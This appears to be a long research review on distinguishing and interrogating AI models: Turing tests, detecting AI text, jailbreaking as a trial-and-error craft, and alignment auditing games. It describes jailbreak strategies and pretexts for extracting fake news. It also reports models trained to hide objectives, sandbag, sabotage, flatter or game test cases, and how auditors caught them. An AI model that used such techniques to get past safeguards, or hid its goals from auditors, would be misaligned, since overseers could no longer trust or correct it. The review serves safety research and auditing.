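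The narrowest community is a group of friends. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) had ten groups of three acquaintances play a game in which one person tried to tell a friend from another friend who was impersonating the first. The interrogators succeeded in 17 of 30 rounds, a result not distinguishable from chance. Closeness seemed to help both interrogators and impersonators. The interrogators failed every round in the closest group but succeeded in every round in the next two. In a second study, friends and colleagues of one of the researchers had to tell him from a language model that could draw on ten years of his messages. They got it right in 13 of 20 rounds, again too few to rule out guessing.

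Neither result is much evidence of how well friends could do with their best questions. Wellyanto and colleagues made the players discuss topics such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, and threatened to disqualify anyone who asked unrelated personal questions. They wanted to prevent questions like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" because these would make the game trivial. The ban is some evidence that inside knowledge matters, and that good questions do too, since remembering a birthday present only helps a friend who asks about it. Students in the San Diego Turing tests had no such ban and could use their shared knowledge of the campus.

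### Knowing the machine

The strongest evidence that familiarity with AI models helps comes from research on finished texts. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to read English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by AI. Four readers who did not use language models for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52% of the human ones. They did little better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5 on average. Five readers who often used the models for writing flagged 93% of the AI articles and about 4% of the human ones. Across all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong once.

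The inexperienced readers suspected any unusual word, while the experienced ones knew which words the models overused. The inexperienced readers also thought that people were more likely than AI to write grammatically correct sentences, when the reverse was true. One of the experienced readers had noticed that AI articles often included invented people named Emily or Sarah. At least one of those names appeared in 63% of the articles by GPT-4o and 70% of those by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

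Nine readers are very few, but the way the researchers found them makes the result more convincing. One of the first five, who edited AI-written text every day, did almost perfectly. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did well on the same articles, though they could easily have failed. The study cannot separate the effect of knowing the machine from that of the close reading that people who write and edit for a living may do anyway.

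The knowledge was also less general than the majority vote suggests. One experienced reader, who relied on words that OpenAI's models overuse, caught fewer of Claude's articles and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in that batch. Another caught at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% when OpenAI's newer o1-pro wrote them, and none when the researchers had told the model to avoid the usual signs. This reader had mistaken contractions and slang for signs of a human author, as the Finnish judges had. The majority vote stayed accurate despite these errors because the readers looked for different things.

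Wang, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, found similar skill in people who had both kinds of inside knowledge. Their 19 readers, native speakers who worked with language models, averaged 87.6% accuracy across nine languages. The readers noticed that machine texts lacked concrete details and, in several languages, cultural and religious nuance. But most of the tasks showed a human and a machine text side by side, which is easier than judging one text alone, and the study had no inexperienced readers for comparison. Accuracy also fell to about 50%, no better than guessing, on Arabic dialect tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles.

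Larger studies from 2026 are much less encouraging. Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), in *TURING*, collected judgments from 214 people on 500 texts and found that they were around 59% accurate. Practice during the study improved accuracy by only 0.1–0.2%. In experiments on moral and other choices, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found that people recognised the source of a written justification more often than chance but less than 75% of the time, and that typing errors and first-person pronouns influenced their judgments.

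Expertise in the subject of a text doesn't seem to help much either. In one study listed in the review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. Other studies in the review found that instructors did little better than chance at spotting machine-written student questions, and that experienced coaches often could not identify AI-written training plans.

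*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) offers at most weak evidence that expertise helps. Participants as a whole could not tell machine-written news from human-written news, but those who called themselves more familiar with fake news were more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. However, about 98% of the texts came from machines, so anyone who habitually suspected a machine would have scored well. Familiarity with fake news also differs from familiarity with language models. The reported numbers seem inconsistent too, because 2,318 judgments from 1,054 people is about two each, although every participant supposedly judged at least five texts.

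These studies conflict less with Russell and colleagues than their headline results suggest. They tested the general public, subject experts, or people who had practised briefly without necessarily learning which answers were right. None singled out people who write with language models every day. It is reasonable to conclude that most people cannot recognise machine-written text but a small group with the right experience can, at least for the kinds of articles and the models that Russell and colleagues used. Nobody has established how large this group is.

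### Reading and questioning

An interrogator needs to know more than a good reader does, but can also do more with that knowledge. An article of several hundred words gives a reader many chances to notice a favourite phrase or an implausible quotation. In the Finnish experiment, witnesses often wrote only two or three sentences, and the model had instructions to sound like an ordinary person. A habit that shows up once in 300 words may not appear in a reply that short. But an interrogator who knows where models fail can steer the conversation there, which a reader of a finished text can't do.

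People who only read conversations do seem to miss something. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) showed 109 students transcripts of earlier Turing tests. The students were right 48.6% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the people who had asked the questions. The gap may partly reflect who they were, since the questioners came from social media and the readers from a university. Rathi, Bergen and Jones later found no significant gap. Many of the students started by looking for formality and correct grammar but became suspicious of excessive informality and misplaced slang, which is the correction the Finnish judges needed.

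So far, people who know more about language models have not won more Turing tests, although such knowledge does help people judge articles. The students who read transcripts were no more accurate if they used chatbots often or said they knew a lot about language models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reports that in a live experiment by Jones and Bergen with 284 participants, neither self-reported knowledge nor frequency of chatbot use was consistently related to accuracy.

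But both measures are crude. Someone can chat with a model every day and never learn how it writes when imitating a person, or what kind of question it handles badly. Russell and colleagues' best readers used models frequently and used them for writing, but a questionnaire about frequency alone would group them with people who often ask a chatbot for recipes.

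## The view that skill is a craft learned by persistent experiment

People learn different things from trying to make a model fail than from asking it for recipes. Those who break models for work or pleasure mostly say they learned by trying something, looking at the reply and trying something else, often without knowing why one version worked and another didn't. If they are right, the skill is more like a potter's than an engineer's, and someone could be very good at it without being able to explain how a language model works.

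*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) gives the fullest account of how these people work. The researchers interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, the two months after ChatGPT's release. Many participants shared jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. The researchers first contacted the people who were most active in online discussions of the subject, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The interviewees included scientists, professors, a professional security tester, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. The researchers also asked participants to demonstrate an attempt during the interview, hoping to bring out knowledge that is hard to put into words.

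The study by Inie and colleagues is good evidence of how prominent practitioners work. It is poor evidence of what makes them good, because the researchers did not score anyone and had no comparison group of people who had tried the same things without success. The participants had also had only weeks to practise on ChatGPT, although some knew earlier models.

### The alchemist mindset

The participants did not agree on a name for what they did. Six called it "prompt engineering", the most common answer, but engineering suggests planning, and one participant said it felt more like hacking at something with a machete. Others spoke of alchemy, spellcasting or scrying. Inie and colleagues used "alchemist mindset" to mean a readiness to mix things together and see what happens without a theory of why. One participant thought the magical vocabulary helped people stay honest about how little they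 understood. The same person preferred to speak of a "pile of powders and potions" rather than a toolbox, because people know what their tools do.

They kept going out of curiosity, and most worked in their own time. One said that an idle question could lead to an hour or two in a "trance state of trial and error". Most of the non-professionals spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on a single attempt.

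A survey of roughly 900 chatbot users, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), found similar motives in a wider population. The 168 men and 60 women who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot said about equally often that they did it to explore its limits, to entertain themselves or to get information it had refused to give. Very recent and very long-term users tried more often than the rest. The newcomers can't have developed much of a craft yet, so willingness to experiment is at most the beginning of the skill.

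Inie and colleagues sorted what participants did into 12 strategies and 35 techniques, which fall into five broad families:

- changing the language or format of a request
- rhetoric, such as persuasion
- imagined worlds with different rules
- fiction and role-play
- stratagems, which include simply asking again

They found that techniques usually go out of date sooner than the strategies behind them, because developers keep updating their models. A memorised trick therefore soon stops working, but someone who understands the strategy behind it can look for another version.

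Experienced participants also claimed to know which approach to try. One credited intuition with "snap judgments about what techniques will work". This claim is central to the craft view, but the interviews can't confirm it. To test it fairly, researchers could have experienced and inexperienced interrogators predict the model's reply before sending each message, and then compare the two groups' accuracy.

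### The working cycle

The accounts describe a cycle that a harmless failure can illustrate. Suppose a travel company's chatbot wrongly tells a customer that the refund deadline has passed.

1. The interrogator forms a guess about the cause. The customer wrote the date as 4/9, and the chatbot may have read 4 September as April 9.
2. The interrogator changes one thing, here by spelling out the month, and leaves the rest of the message alone. A new conversation keeps earlier messages from influencing the reply.
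3. The interrogator compares the two versions several times each, since replies vary. If the chatbot is wrong eight times out of ten with the numerals and once out of ten with the month spelled out, the guess looks good. If it is wrong six times and five times, the cause probably lies elsewhere.
4. The interrogator keeps what worked, both the particular message and the more general lesson that this chatbot handles ambiguous dates badly.
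5. The interrogator shares the result, and other people try it on other systems.

The same reasoning applies when a model refuses a request, except that the interrogator guesses at the reason for the refusal, such as the topic, the wording or the apparent purpose.

Few participants were this orderly. Inie and colleagues compare the participants' work to what the philosopher Donald Schön called reflection-in-action, or working out what to do while doing it. Some participants kept spreadsheets to compare models, but most had no system for recording their prompts or the replies, and many thought they should have one. This is a weakness in a craft that depends on comparison. Someone who relies on memory will probably remember a striking success better than the many failures before it, and may credit the success to whatever they changed last.

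The cycle also requires the interrogator to recognise a success. One participant in the interviews wrote the model's hidden instructions himself or herself, so it was obvious when the model revealed something it should have concealed. Success is often harder to recognise. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse collections of test prompts. Some had seen a model refuse a request and then fulfil it later in the same reply. Others had techniques that worked once and failed the next time. One pointed out that a model may answer a dangerous question with invented instructions that wouldn't work. An interrogator who counts every such reply as a success gets feedback within seconds, but some of it is wrong, so more practice will reinforce the wrong lesson.

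### Learning from each other

Inie and colleagues call the activity a team effort, even though most participants belonged to no formal team. One participant estimated that at most a dozen people on Twitter were really active, and compared their exchanges to improvised theatre, in which everyone plays with the same idea over and over. A member of one company's red team said the team had begun with an academic framework, then started over and did what Twitter users were doing.

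Sharing saves newcomers from repeating others' failures. *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale* (2026) describes similar learning among users of the image generator Midjourney, who treated prompting as a craft and developed it through trial and error and shared knowledge. For jailbreaks, the quickest exchanges seem to happen in group chats. *PrompTrend* (2025) tracked jailbreaks across online communities and found that 42.9% of them first appeared on the chat platform Discord, where people can respond to each other's attempts in real time.

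The same channels encourage imitation. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) describes JailbreakChat, a website that operated from early 2023 to 2024. Members uploaded prompts and voted them up or down based on whether they worked, and the site put those with the most net votes at the top. A visitor could therefore find a popular prompt in seconds without learning why it worked or what its author had tried before it.

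Copied prompts often fail, however. In the *PrompTrend* tests, attacks from Discord succeeded only 2.8% of the time, those from Reddit 2.1%, and those from the code-sharing site GitHub 1.3%. Developers can read the same forums, and Inie and colleagues say that many of the techniques they saw no longer work on popular models, partly because the community shares them so openly. A beginner can start with a borrowed prompt, but somebody has to adapt it once it fails.

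It isn't clear that communities get much better at interrogating AI systems over time. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. Users' strategies stayed much the same while the models' replies became less toxic. This is only moderate evidence against the idea that the craft steadily accumulates. Complexity is not the same as skill, since an experienced interrogator may need a shorter message than a beginner. The most capable people also may not publish their best work.

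### An experiment with novices and experts

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared experienced and inexperienced people directly. The 92 participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The 46 who gave themselves 6 or more counted as experts, and the other 46 as novices. Everyone tried to get GPT-3.5 to write a detailed and believable fake news story, and half of each group could use ChatGPT as an assistant. Participants could make as many attempts as they liked and stop at any time, but they couldn't talk to each other. GPT-3.5 is now a very old model, so the results are more useful as evidence about people than about which jailbreaks work today.

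Thirty-nine novices and 11 experts began by simply asking for the fake story, and every direct request failed. Twenty-one novices then made a small change, such as telling the model to override its restrictions, which also failed. The experts mostly skipped this stage, presumably because they already knew how the model would respond. They were also more likely than novices to get detailed answers and to succeed in several ways. Some novices got only refusals, but many succeeded without special training.

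Yu and colleagues report that 41 of the 46 experts imitated existing jailbreaks to some degree, often reusing the same keywords (the 95.3% they give for this does not fit a group of 46). The novices' ideas were more varied. Some novices invented a kind of pretext that the researchers had not seen before, claiming that the request was meant to protect someone, and each participant who used it got at least one detailed answer. The researchers suggest that novices were more original because they had seen fewer examples.

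Who is better therefore depends on the aim. The experts had the advantage in getting a forbidden answer quickly. But if a developer wants to discover unreported weaknesses, ten people who copy the same popular prompt may be less useful than ten beginners with different ideas.

Help from ChatGPT made no statistically significant difference (p = 0.116, against the researchers' lenient threshold of 0.1). With 46 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. ChatGPT also refused to help when participants told it outright what they wanted, so using it well took some skill.

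### Practice, patience or borrowed methods?

The experts' better results fit the craft view, but also several others. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that self-ratings are subjective. A person who enjoys puzzles or writes well might succeed more often and feel more knowledgeable without practice having caused either. The researchers answer that the groups differed consistently in approach as well as success, so the ratings must have captured something real. That is fair, but it doesn't show that practice caused the difference. Few participants rated themselves 8 or higher, so the study provides little evidence about people at the very top of the scale.

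Sheer patience could also produce such a gap. If each attempt has the same chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, then over n attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose every attempt has a 2% chance of success, no matter who makes it. A person who gives up after 10 attempts has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, while a person who makes 100 attempts has an 87% chance. The second person looks far more skilled but has learned nothing. Yu and colleagues scored participants by their best result and by the sum of all their results, and both tend to rise with the number of attempts. To show that experiment builds skill, a study would have to find that the chance of success per attempt rises with practice, or that experienced people need fewer attempts.

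The third possibility is that the experts knew more published methods. The experiment gave novices no examples, so it can't show how much of the gap a short reading list would have closed. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, offer indirect evidence that examples matter. They had an AI model write and refine attacks on four other models and on itself, following instructions adapted from real exercises with human testers. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. But the instructions came from only five templates, which also differed in other ways. People might also benefit less from examples than the AI attacker did, or copy them too closely.

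Some of this knowledge is hard to separate from craft. The experts knew a fact about the machine, that a direct request will fail, but they could have read it on a forum or learned it from repeated refusals. On an unfamiliar model, someone who had only memorised prompts would lose most of their advantage once those prompts stopped working, while someone who had learned to investigate refusals should recover faster than a beginner. Yu and colleagues tested everyone on one model and one request, so they could not distinguish between these two kinds of expert.

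### Longer conversations

Yu and colleagues told participants to make each attempt in a separate conversation, which made the results easier to compare but left out much of what an interrogator can do over several messages. In a longer exchange, as in Turing's oral examination, each reply can suggest the next question, and a copied opening helps little once the model answers unexpectedly. If persistent experiment builds a feel for models, it should matter most in these longer exchanges.

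Test designers have mostly focused on single messages. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners, of whom 19 worked on single-turn tests and three on multi-turn tests. The interviewees still stressed that good red-teaming should include longer exchanges, because a user can hide the purpose of a conversation at first and a model that refuses an explicit request may comply later. The researchers cite Singhania and colleagues, who found certain models 71% more vulnerable after five turns in English.

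One reason for the neglect may be how practitioners think of the task. Twenty of the 22 interviewees saw red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible messages, with the goal of covering as much of it as possible. Such a search favours many short attempts over one long conversation. One interviewee, who had a background in machine learning, said that rewriting prompts contributed little to the technology. All 22 were computer scientists and most were doctoral students, so they are not a representative sample of people who test models.

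Social judgement also matters in these conversations, and trial and error alone may not teach it. One interviewee asked a model in English and Chinese whether long mobile phone use would harm their eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. Another interviewee warned that a reply in correct Korean can still sound strange to a Korean. A tester who doesn't know the language and its customs could repeat the experiment many times without noticing the problem.

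Some testers try to imagine themselves as users. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red-teaming in China, more than half of whom had less than a year's experience. One said he took the user's perspective when deciding what to ask, and another's company trained particularly aggressive users to work alongside its professionals. But when asked whom they were trying to protect, the participants gave vague answers. Real users may also behave in ways that such testers don't think of. *RICoTA* (2025) draws on conversations in which people tried to "tame" a social chatbot named Luda. According to the paper, artificial test data could not reproduce the mixture of trust, doubt, affection and hostility in these conversations.

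Software may help testers get beyond their own habits. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a tool that uses an AI model to rewrite test messages from the point of view of an imaginary user they describe. The suggestions led participants to try directions they would not have thought of, even when they didn't follow them closely. This is consistent with the findings of Yu and colleagues, who measured success at one fixed task, not the range of ideas. But a think-aloud study of 11 people is too small to show how much the tool improved their results.

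Deng and colleagues also found that participants were more reluctant to escalate harmful content when they wrote as "I" than when they described someone else. The cheerful talk of alchemy can obscure the emotional strain of persistence. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that red-teamers actively help produce distressing material, whereas content moderators mostly look at what others have made, and warns that this may harm red-teamers' mental health. A tester with plenty of ideas left to try may therefore stop before finding a flaw because continuing is unpleasant.

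## The view that access and tools matter more than the person

On this view, an ordinary investigator with better tools and access will beat a gifted one who has only a chat window. A program can send a thousand more messages after a human tester gets tired. If a developer shares the training data, an auditor may be able to find what is hidden in the model without questioning it.

### Four teams and a hidden goal

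The best-known evidence comes from an auditing game in the 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a secret goal and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model.

The goal involved reward models, programs that score a language model's replies during training so that people don't have to rate every one. Reward models make mistakes, and a language model can earn high scores by exploiting those mistakes even when users would prefer a different answer. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about such mistakes, then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited mistakes that appeared only in the documents, which suggests a general tendency to do whatever reward models rate highly, not just a set of separate habits. They then trained it to conceal this goal when asked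 about it.

The teams did not know the goal or how the model had acquired it. Three of them could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it did not find the goal. Between them, the successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can often match to a topic.

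The training data probably helped these teams as much as the door log helped the museum's investigator. A researcher who found the documents could read about a particular mistake and check whether the model exploited it. Without the documents, a team might notice odd habits in conversation but would have to guess what connected them, because the model had learned not to explain.

Still, comparing four teams can't show whether access or talent made the difference. Each team had different members, and only one had the narrow access. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the team with narrow access.

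### Investigators without a memory

The teams can't simply swap access and play again, because the players already know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) add in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* that auditors vary in skill and that recruiting enough experts for statistically meaningful results is nearly impossible. They therefore had AI agents play the game. An agent is a language model that can use tools and choose its own next steps. Any number of copies can start from the same state, with no memory of earlier games. If copies with a given tool succeed more often than copies without it, the difference can't be due to talent.

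A single agent found the hidden goal 13% of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time, so pooling many agents gained less than it could have. Either the agents repeated each other's mistakes, or the pooling sometimes missed the right answer even when an agent had found it.

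Bricken and colleagues found that reading the model's internals and searching its training data were key to their agents winning the game. This supports the access explanation for the human teams' results, though not conclusively. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, and the agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways that a person wouldn't. A tool that helps such an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

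### AuditBench

A study of one model with one hidden goal is also weak evidence about other models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These behaviours include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that displayed it or with documents that described it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which produced four versions of each behaviour. Before this training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. The more effective method cut these rates to about 2% and 1%.

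The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it also had one of 12 additional tools. It ran 16 times for every combination of model and tool set, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations, far more than human teams could carry out. Each run ended with up to ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right. The success rates are generous because wrong guesses were not penalized, but they still allow a fair comparison between tools.

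| What the agent had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's side of a conversation, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Having the model finish a reply already begun, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
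| Adjusting the model's internals to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The two most successful tools make the model write text outside its usual role as an assistant, while the third keeps it in that role but supplies the first words of its reply. In one case, a model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, and the agent rarely noticed this in ordinary conversation. When a tool made the model write users' messages, the users it wrote claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated employees of different companies, and the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had planted it.

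The agent did no better with these techniques than with conversation alone until a helper model wrote many varied inputs and returned all the results. The techniques helped only when they were used thoroughly, which the agent didn't do on its own.

Tools that read or adjust the model's internals helped less. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker protection against confessing, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger protection, the agent did worse with nine of the 12 tools than with conversation alone, and no tool raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

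This seems to conflict with the four-team game, where the team without access to the model's internals lost. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret, such as a word or the user's gender, and had a smaller AI model guess it. They also found that the most effective methods used only the models' inputs and outputs, though reading the internals consistently helped.

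The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the losing human team had no access to the training data or the model's internals. None of the 12 tools in *AuditBench* searched the training data, so its results don't measure the value of that access. "Black-box" access, the usual term for working without a model's internals, can also include much more than a chat window. Some of the most effective techniques require control over the conversation format that ordinary chat users don't have. An outside assessor with black-box access may therefore have good tools or hardly any.

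Planted behaviours may also be easier or harder to find than those that arise by accident. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest kind of model to 22.2% on the hardest. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an audit of models with planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical settings. The more often a model stated its bias openly, the more often an auditing agent found it by questioning, with a correlation of 0.79. A high score in an auditing game may therefore partly reflect how often the model openly states its planted behaviour.

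### Good tools in the wrong hands

A tool can also produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. To measure this, Sheshadri and colleagues ran each tool without an agent and had a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's success rate, a difference the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

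One reason is that agents neglect their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper model, the agent never used it. Tools can also distract. Agents that had read Petri's transcripts questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents that had read them spent their questions on ideas from the transcripts. The internal adjustment for honesty was worse, because it often made models report faults they did not have, which led the agent to pursue false leads.

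The agents struggled most with turning evidence into the right idea. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that fitted the test cases and presenting it as a complete solution. A sparse autoencoder detected activity related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of checking for this kind of cheating. Another model became more cheerful as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agents still mistook it for flattery.

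Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 was not the strongest model of its time, and a better investigator might have learned more from the same hints. But that would support the view that the investigator's skill matters. If success depends on how well someone uses a tool, it depends on both access and skill, and there may be no general answer to which matters more.

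### Software against people

In red-teaming, software has the simpler advantage of being able to make far more attempts. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 security challenges. Only 1.97% of the attempts succeeded, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they tried. Those who used automation on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked by hand.

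The software alone does not explain this 22-point advantage. Users chose their own methods, and someone who can write a program to attack a model may be more skilled or more determined to begin with. The researchers also treated a high number of messages as a sign of automation, so their comparison is partly between persistent users and those who gave up early. Automation did best on challenges that required systematic search. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, people who solved them by hand did so about five times faster.

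Experienced people still had an advantage in 2025. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that human red-teamers in a competition with more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario tested.

By July 2026 the balance had shifted toward automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that learned by sending messages, observing the replies and trying again, while the models it attacked learned to resist. OpenAI tested it on prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. The attacking model succeeded in 84% of scenarios that were new to it, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

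The difference is too large to dismiss, but it doesn't show that skill no longer matters. The software's advantage came from a huge amount of practice, as the craft view would predict, though a machine did the practising. The human figure also depends on who took part and how many attempts they made. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues that success rates in red-teaming are comparable only if they validly measure the same thing. In particular, the average tester's result is weak evidence of how well the best tester would do.

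*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) predicts that people will fall further behind. In tests of more than 600 pairings of an attacking model with a target model, success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The paper forecasts a steady decline in human success as models advance, treating a human red-teamer as an attacker whose ability never improves. The forecast represents the human by a score on a test of academic knowledge, a rough stand-in for skill at red-teaming, and leaves out people who use AI tools themselves. An attacking model's success was also more closely related to its scores in subjects such as psychology than to those in science and mathematics. Knowing how to persuade may therefore matter more than technical knowledge, at least for attacks that imitate human ones.

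People and software also miss different attacks. Panfilov and colleagues note that human testers often fail to find inputs that look unnatural but work very well, which software can discover when it has access to a model's internals. People have discovered some strategies that automated methods did not produce on their own, including attacks that develop over several messages. This division may not last, since OpenAI reports that an early version of its attacking model found a new class of attack.

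Recognising harm may be harder to automate than causing a failure. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) cites studies of red-teaming practice which found that automation broadens coverage but lacks the sense of context and the ethical reasoning needed to identify real-world harms. A program can try a question in fifty languages, but it may fail to flag a polite reply that would encourage somebody to ignore a medical problem. Combining human judgment with automated tools may also help. Among the 11 practitioners who used a tool to rewrite their test messages, Deng and colleagues found that editing the tool's suggestions more was associated with more success (r = 0.79), and writing more imaginary users with less (r = −0.68). The sample is small, and the more capable testers may simply have preferred to edit.

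### What the investigator still has to do

Like the museum's investigator, an auditor also needs some idea of the right subject before questioning can help much. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers trained models to secretly favour a particular party, and audits without access to the models' internals failed to detect this. Detection improved only modestly when the auditors knew whom the model favoured.

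Access to the internals does not remove the need for judgement either. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) asked a team of three or four people which of five models were sandbagging, or concealing how capable they were. The team had the models' weights (the numbers that make up a model) and 160 person-hours for the first phase. Two of the models were sandbagging, so calling all five honest would have been right for three, but the team classified only one correctly.

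The team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team had relied mainly on questioning the models and reading transcripts, and strange but harmless habits made the honest models look suspicious. It also had probes, which are simple detectors for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes would have led to somewhat better verdicts, but the team did not trust them enough to give them much weight. This caution was understandable, because the probes also raised false alarms and were hard to check. The team had to decide which of two conflicting kinds of evidence to believe, and more access had only complicated that decision.

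In the second phase, the same team had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagger on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The team used this to catch Cedar and clear one of the honest models, but it also dropped its correct suspicion of the other sandbagger, so it finished with two right out of five. Taylor and colleagues concluded afterwards that the team would probably have caught that sandbagger and cleared another honest model if it had run the same training test on them with the right tasks. The team ran out of time. With the same access and a better choice of what to test first, it might have been right about four models, although such choices are much easier in hindsight.

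This game comes closer than the four-team game to isolating the effect of access, because the people stayed the same while their tools improved. The improvement was small. But the team also had more time and more experience with the models in the second phase, and one team can't show what others would have done.

In a game at Anthropic, a human auditor found saboteurs that an automated agent's summary had missed. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues described the game in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026). They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, without training them to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. The automated auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its summary report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. The human auditor then read some of the transcripts with the most worrying scores and correctly identified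 all five models within the two hours allowed.

The agent had already collected the evidence against the other two saboteurs and had nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual transcripts. But it missed that evidence when it combined thousands of results, because even the harmless models misbehaved in vague, erratic ways. One of the most useful scores measured unprompted bizarre behaviour, and the auditor followed it up by reading the conversations. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones.

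The auditor was Sam Bowman, who co-wrote the study and has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits. The result therefore shows that an experienced person can add something to a capable tool. No beginner took part, so we don't know whether one would have found the saboteurs with the same transcripts and the same two hours.

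## Which questions work, and for how long?

Most people who question an AI system have only a chat window, so what they find out depends on what they ask. The fullest record of what people ask when they suspect they are talking to a machine comes from a series of Turing tests that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen began at the University of California San Diego in 2023. They sorted the conversations by line of questioning and repeated the test as the models improved, so their results give some idea of which questions work against language models and for how long.

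### The San Diego tests

Anyone could play the first test on a public website. The interrogator exchanged messages of up to 300 characters with one witness for at most five minutes. Jones and Bergen tried many persona prompts. GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of its games with the best prompt and in 6% with the worst, while human witnesses passed in 66%. The players were unpaid volunteers from social media, and some of the human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun.

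Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each person played once, randomly assigned either to be a human witness or to question one kind of witness. Questioners judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, GPT-3.5 50%, and the actual humans 67%.

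In both tests the interrogator judged a single witness. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) returned to Turing's own design, in which the interrogator questions a human and a machine side by side. The 126 students and 158 Prolific workers each played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness. Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of its games, which is worse than chance. Jones and Bergen then tripled the time limit and repeated the test with 205 more Prolific workers, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 by then.

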